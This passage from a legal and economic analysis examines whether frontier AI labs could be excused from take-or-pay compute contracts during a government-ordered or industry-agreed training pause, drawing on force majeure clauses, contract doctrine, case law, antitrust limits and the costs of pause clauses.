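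The lab must also try to reduce the harm. In *J.P. Morgan Ventures v. Miami Wind I* (2022), a winter storm kept wind-farm owners from generating the electricity they had promised. A New York court held that they should have bought it elsewhere, even though prices had soared. For a lab, reducing the harm would probably mean moving other work onto the machines or looking for someone to take them over.

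Finally, the order must have caused the problem. In a 2025 case that Quinn Emanuel cites, a gas seller blamed government orders issued during the same storm, but it had reduced the buyer's priority hours before the orders arrived. A lab that had already paused voluntarily could face the same objection. If the US government banned new pretraining runs in December 2026, Anthropic's suppliers could point out that it had already delayed its next run until January.

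### Excuses outside the contract

If the clause doesn't help, a lab could turn to doctrines that apply without any special wording. They are hard to use when the parties have already divided the risk in a force majeure clause. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that many courts follow, describes them in these sections:

| Section | When it applies | Effect |
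|---|---|---|
| 261, impracticability | An event that the parties assumed wouldn't happen makes performance impracticable, through no fault of the party | Ends the duty |
| 264, government orders | Complying with a government order is what makes performance impracticable | The order counts as such an event |
| 265, frustration of purpose | Such an event substantially defeats a party's main purpose, though it could still perform | Ends its remaining duties |
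| 269, temporary excuse | The problem is only temporary | Suspends the duty, and ends it only if later performance would be materially more burdensome |

The contract's wording or the circumstances can rule out relief under sections 261 and 265.

Section 264 covers government orders, but in a pause it would mostly help suppliers, who can't deliver from a data centre the government has closed. A lab's main duty under a compute contract is to pay, and an order to stop training doesn't make payment impracticable.

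The lab would therefore need to show frustration of purpose. The classic example is *Krell v. Henry* (1903), in which a man rented rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The procession was postponed because the king was ill, and the court excused the man from paying the rest of the rent. He could still have used the rooms, but both sides knew he had wanted them only for the procession.

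*Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944) is a closer match for AI labs. A California dealer leased a site in 1941 to sell new cars, and a few months later the federal government sharply restricted new-car sales because of the war. The landlord offered to lower the rent and let the dealer sublet the site or use it for other business, but the dealer left. California's supreme court held that he still owed the rent, because the site kept much of its value and he could have foreseen wartime restrictions when he signed.

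A supplier could do what that landlord did. OpenAI needs CoreWeave's consent to resell capacity, and if CoreWeave refused during a pause, OpenAI could argue more strongly that the machines had become useless to it. CoreWeave could remove that argument by consenting, and still hold OpenAI to the full price.

Even if a lab won, a six-month pause would normally suspend its duties under Section 269 only for those months and leave the rest of a seven-year contract in force. The lab would have a stronger case for ending the contract altogether if the chips were obsolete by the time the order ended.

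Different rules may apply when the lab buys chips rather than a cloud service. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, governs sales of goods. Its section on impracticability, 2-615, protects sellers that comply with a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. The section doesn't mention buyers, but under the official comments a buyer may be able to claim similar relief.

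Chip leases can be even stricter. Under Article 2A of the code, a business that accepts equipment under a "finance lease" generally can't cancel its promise to pay or claim an excuse without the consent of the party it owes. In such a lease, the lessor essentially finances equipment that it doesn't make or choose. The lease between Anthropic and the special-purpose company that bought Google's chips may qualify. If it does, Anthropic would probably have to keep paying for those chips through almost any pause. Broadcom supplies some of its own equipment, so its leases may not qualify, but a lease can impose the same duty through its own terms.

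### Four buyers that asked courts for relief

The most encouraging case for a lab is *International Minerals & Chemical v. Llano* (1985). International Minerals processed potash in New Mexico and had a take-or-pay contract for natural gas. When a new state rule limited dust emissions from potash plants, the company shut down equipment that had burned much of the gas. A federal appeals court relieved it of paying for the gas it no longer took. The court also held that the company could cooperate with the regulator in good faith and didn't have to resist until the last possible moment.

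But the contract had an unusual term that lowered the minimum bill if the buyer was "unable to receive gas" for reasons beyond its control. The court used the law on impracticability to decide what "unable" meant. The decision would help a lab much less if its contract had no similar term. International Minerals had also lost its practical use for the gas, whereas a lab under a training ban would have many other uses for its chips.

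A year later, another appeals court ruled against the buyer in *Northern Indiana Public Service v. Carbon County Coal* (1986). The utility had agreed in 1978 to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years. By 1985 the contract price had risen from $24 to $44 a ton. Indiana's regulator told the utility to buy cheaper electricity from other companies where possible and limited how much of its own higher costs the utility could pass on to customers.

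The utility's force majeure clause covered government orders that prevented it from using the coal. The court held that this order did not prevent the utility from using the coal, because it could still burn it, though at a loss. The utility had accepted the risk that coal would become cheaper when it agreed to a price that could rise but not fall below a set level. It had to pay $181 million in damages.

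*Kyocera v. Hemlock Semiconductor* (2015) involved a take-or-pay contract for polysilicon, the raw material in most solar panels. Kyocera argued that acts of government, namely Chinese subsidies and the resulting trade dispute, had made its panels unprofitable. A Michigan appeals court decided that the real problem was low prices. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court commented that Kyocera could have negotiated a clause covering losses from government manipulation of the market, but hadn't.

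In *Seadrill v. Tullow* (2018), a government order stopped the buyer's work. Tullow, an oil company, had hired a rig to drill off Ghana for about $600,000 a day. In 2015 an international tribunal hearing a border dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire ordered Ghana to prevent new drilling in the disputed area. Tullow ended the contract under its force majeure clause, which listed a drilling moratorium.

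The English court accepted that the moratorium was a listed event, but Tullow still lost and owed Seadrill about $250 million. Tullow had also planned to use the rig in another field, but the government hadn't approved its plans there, and a delay in approval wasn't a listed event. The moratorium therefore wasn't the only reason the rig stood idle. The judge also found that Tullow hadn't made reasonable efforts to find other work for the rig.

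English decisions don't bind American courts, but a lab would face much the same questions there. If customers had already begun leaving when a ban took effect, the lab's supplier would argue that weak demand rather than the ban had left the machines idle. Chips are also easier to redeploy than a rig, because Tullow needed an approved well, whereas a lab can often switch machines to serving customers quickly.

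### How four kinds of pause would fare

| Pause | What the supplier can still deliver | Lab's claim to stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Everything | Weak |
| Order to withdraw a model | Everything | Very weak |
| Order closing a data centre | Nothing from that site | Strong for cloud services, weaker for leases |
| Pause agreed among labs | Everything | Almost none |

Under a ban on large training runs, a lab would have the best argument if its contract described the machines as a training cluster and they were badly suited to anything else. The lab could then argue that the ban had defeated the purpose of the deal, and its case would be stronger if it couldn't find a buyer for the capacity at any reasonable price. But the same chips can usually serve customers, and OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave allows this. A low resale price probably wouldn't be enough, because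 courts regularly reject claims that a deal has merely become unprofitable.

The government could instead order cloud companies not to host large training runs. A lab might then argue that its supplier was no longer fully performing the contract. The supplier would answer that it still offered the same machines for every lawful use, and under OpenAI's agreement it would have a good case for charging the full fee.

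An order to withdraw a model could hurt a lab's finances far more than a training ban, yet give it a weaker legal claim. The lab would lose revenue, perhaps billions of dollars a month, but the machines would work as before. A shortage of money normally doesn't excuse a buyer from paying, even when someone else caused it. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2025 New York federal case in which a company's dispute with its lenders cut off its cash. The court held that a clause covering causes beyond the company's control did not excuse the company.

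A government order closing a data centre gives the lab its best claim to stop paying, because the supplier can't deliver. But a lab that leases the building may be in the same position as the cinema company in Delaware. Relief under one contract also doesn't automatically extend to others. If OpenAI were excused from paying CoreWeave for a closed site, CoreWeave might still owe rent to its landlord and interest to its lenders.

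Governments could therefore decide who bears the cost of a pause by choosing whom to order to stop. An order to data centres would put much of the initial loss on suppliers and their lenders, while the same order to labs would leave it with the labs. A regulator concerned only with safety might make this choice without realising that it shifts tens of billions of dollars in losses.

If the labs agreed among themselves to pause, their suppliers would say that the labs had chosen to leave the machines idle. In *Macalloy v. Metallurg* (2001), a New York court refused to excuse a company that had voluntarily closed its plant because environmental rules made it expensive to run. A lab that paused under a private agreement would have an even weaker excuse, because no government order or rule would apply to it.

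The agreement might also be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its justification, and a joint pause looks like one. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

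The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead sees little danger if each lab decides for itself under public pressure. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor would be more defensible than one agreement signed by all the labs. The features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also be evidence of an unlawful agreement. Labs could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm caused.

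An informal government request falls somewhere between an order and a voluntary pause. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an appeals court accepted that informal government pressure to put military orders first could excuse late deliveries of airliners. *Llano* also supports excusing companies that cooperate before they have to. But the court in *Macalloy* reached the opposite conclusion, and CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI gives relief only for events a party can't reasonably avoid. A lab that wanted relief would be much safer with a binding written order than with an informal request.

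### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a lab to withdraw models from sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

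The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, but it trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

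Neither Anthropic's two statements nor the press and law-firm accounts of the order mention a supplier excusing any compute payment. This isn't surprising, because the order restricted who could use two models and did not stop Google, Amazon or SpaceX from delivering machines. Anthropic was short of compute that spring and could still use the capacity for its other models and for research.

Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, so the 18 days between the order and its removal cost it roughly $1.1 billion. Even a cancellation right like OpenAI's wouldn't have helped, because the order ended before 30 days had passed. Anthropic's right to leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice needs no legal excuse, but it wouldn't have helped either.

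A longer order would have raised a harder question about what caused the loss of American customers. The directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic also cut off Americans because it couldn't tell the two groups apart. Anthropic could have cited *Llano* and argued that cutting off both was the only practical way to comply. A supplier could have replied that the loss came from Anthropic's failure to build a nationality check.

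Suppliers might also have blamed Anthropic for the order itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that agrees. Blaming Anthropic for those descriptions is a weak legal argument, because warning about a danger isn't normally a fault. The argument would be stronger if a lab had ignored a known security problem.

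### Whether a lab should have seen a pause coming

A court may refuse to excuse a lab that could have foreseen the pause when it signed the contract, so the date of each contract matters. OpenAI signed its agreement with CoreWeave in May 2025, more than a year before the Fable 5 order. Anthropic signed or amended many of its largest contracts after the order, when it knew from experience that the government might act. Amending an older contract could also weaken Anthropic's position on it, if a court decided that the company had accepted the risk again.

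The idea of a pause is older than any of these contracts. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. But the letter was a request to companies, which ignored it, and it would have been hard to predict from the letter that a government would order a pause.

By the end of June 2026, the risk was much more concrete. Anthropic had said publicly that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention.

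Suppliers could find further evidence that a pause was foreseeable in the labs' own documents. Quinn Emanuel advises a party resisting a force majeure claim to check the other side's board papers, financing documents and public disclosures. Anthropic's Form S-1 warns of catastrophic risks, and Amodei has asked Congress for a power to block dangerous training. That request would make it hard for Anthropic to argue in court that a government-ordered pause was unforeseeable.

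Foreseeability doesn't always defeat a claim, though. According to the *Restatement*'s comments, parties may have assumed an event wouldn't happen even if they could have foreseen it. People regularly leave remote risks out of contracts, often because bargaining over every one would take too long. New York is stricter. In *Kel Kim*, the state's highest court required that the event be one the party couldn't have foreseen or guarded against in the contract.

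Foreseeability also matters less when the parties have listed an event, since the list shows they thought about it. But OpenAI's clause complicates this, because after "government actions or restrictions" it adds "any other similar unforeseeable event". CoreWeave could argue that the word "other" means the listed events must be unforeseeable as well. OpenAI could answer that the list also includes wars and pandemics, which everyone knows happen.

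### What a pause clause might cost

Labs could avoid most of this uncertainty by negotiating an express pause clause that defines which orders count, whether payments stop or are only postponed, and how long the relief lasts. The clause would also need to cover orders that let a lab use the machines for some purposes but not others.

No public contract offers a market price for such a clause, but a simple example gives a rough idea. Suppose a lab pays 100 a year, and a government pause would last six months. The supplier would lose 50 in fees, minus whatever it earned by renting the machines to someone else. The table shows its average loss per year:

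| Chance of a pause in any year | New customers pay 70% of the old price | New customers pay 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 3 | 7 |

The lower resale price is more realistic if every leading lab has to pause together. At that price, and with a 5% annual chance of a pause, the clause would add about 1.75% to the bill. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, so it would pay about $600 million a year for protection worth $17 billion in a six-month pause.

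Suppliers would probably charge more than this. Their lenders rely on the lab's payments, and a single order could stop payments from several labs at once, so lenders couldn't spread the risk by financing many data centres. If a supplier had borrowed 300 against a contract that paid 100 a year, each extra percentage point of interest would cost it 3 a year, which is more than the expected loss in most rows of the table.

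Existing loans suggest that lenders care a lot about who stands behind the payments. Quinn Emanuel reports that CoreWeave paid about 11% on a 2024 loan secured by its chips and customer contracts. TeraWulf paid 7.75% on bonds for a data centre in New York state, where Google had promised to step in if the tenant defaulted. The borrowers and loans differ in other ways, so the gap in rates doesn't measure what lenders charge for pause risk. But Google received rights to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf in return for its promise, which shows that a company willing to take on a tenant's default risk can ask for a lot.

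A narrower clause would be cheaper. It could require the lab to keep paying enough during a pause to cover the supplier's interest and loan repayments, and let it postpone the rest. Lenders would then have little reason to object, but the supplier would still want compensation for chips that lost value while idle.

Suppliers would also worry that a lab with disappointing sales might welcome a pause that cut its compute bill, or even lobby for one. Limiting the clause to binding orders that cover the whole industry would reduce this risk, but the lab would then get no relief from an order like the one against Fable 5, which applied only to Anthropic.

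### A law that suspended payments

Congress could write payment relief into the law that orders a pause. Such a law would also solve most of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal command aren't conspiring. But if the law only required labs to stop training, they would still have to pay for the compute they had committed to buy.

The labs probably couldn't make the government pay those bills. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a low price, but the government took over the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused the company compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A lab paying for machines left idle by a pause would have a similar problem.

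If Congress suspended the payments, the suppliers would have a better claim than the labs in that example, because the law would directly interfere with money they were due. They could argue that the government had taken their property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed landlords to pursue such a claim over the pandemic ban on evictions. The government would reply that it often changes the terms of private contracts when it regulates an industry, and that a temporary delay is a modest burden.

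State governments face an additional limit because the US Constitution forbids them to impair contracts, though courts allow some emergency measures. In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a Minnesota law that gave struggling borrowers more time to save their homes from foreclosure. The relief was temporary, and borrowers had to pay reasonable rent during that time. A state law that let labs postpone part of their bills would be easier to defend than one that cancelled them.

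The cost of compensation would depend mainly on whether the law cancelled payments or postponed them. At the average rate Anthropic owes from late 2027 to 2030, six months of compute payments come to about $58 billion. If a law cancelled them, the suppliers could claim most of that sum, minus what they earned from other customers. If it postponed each payment by six months at 7% interest, the financing cost would be about $2 billion, plus any value the chips lost while idle. A government could offer to pay that much in advance, which would give suppliers less reason to challenge the law and lenders less reason to panic when it took effect.
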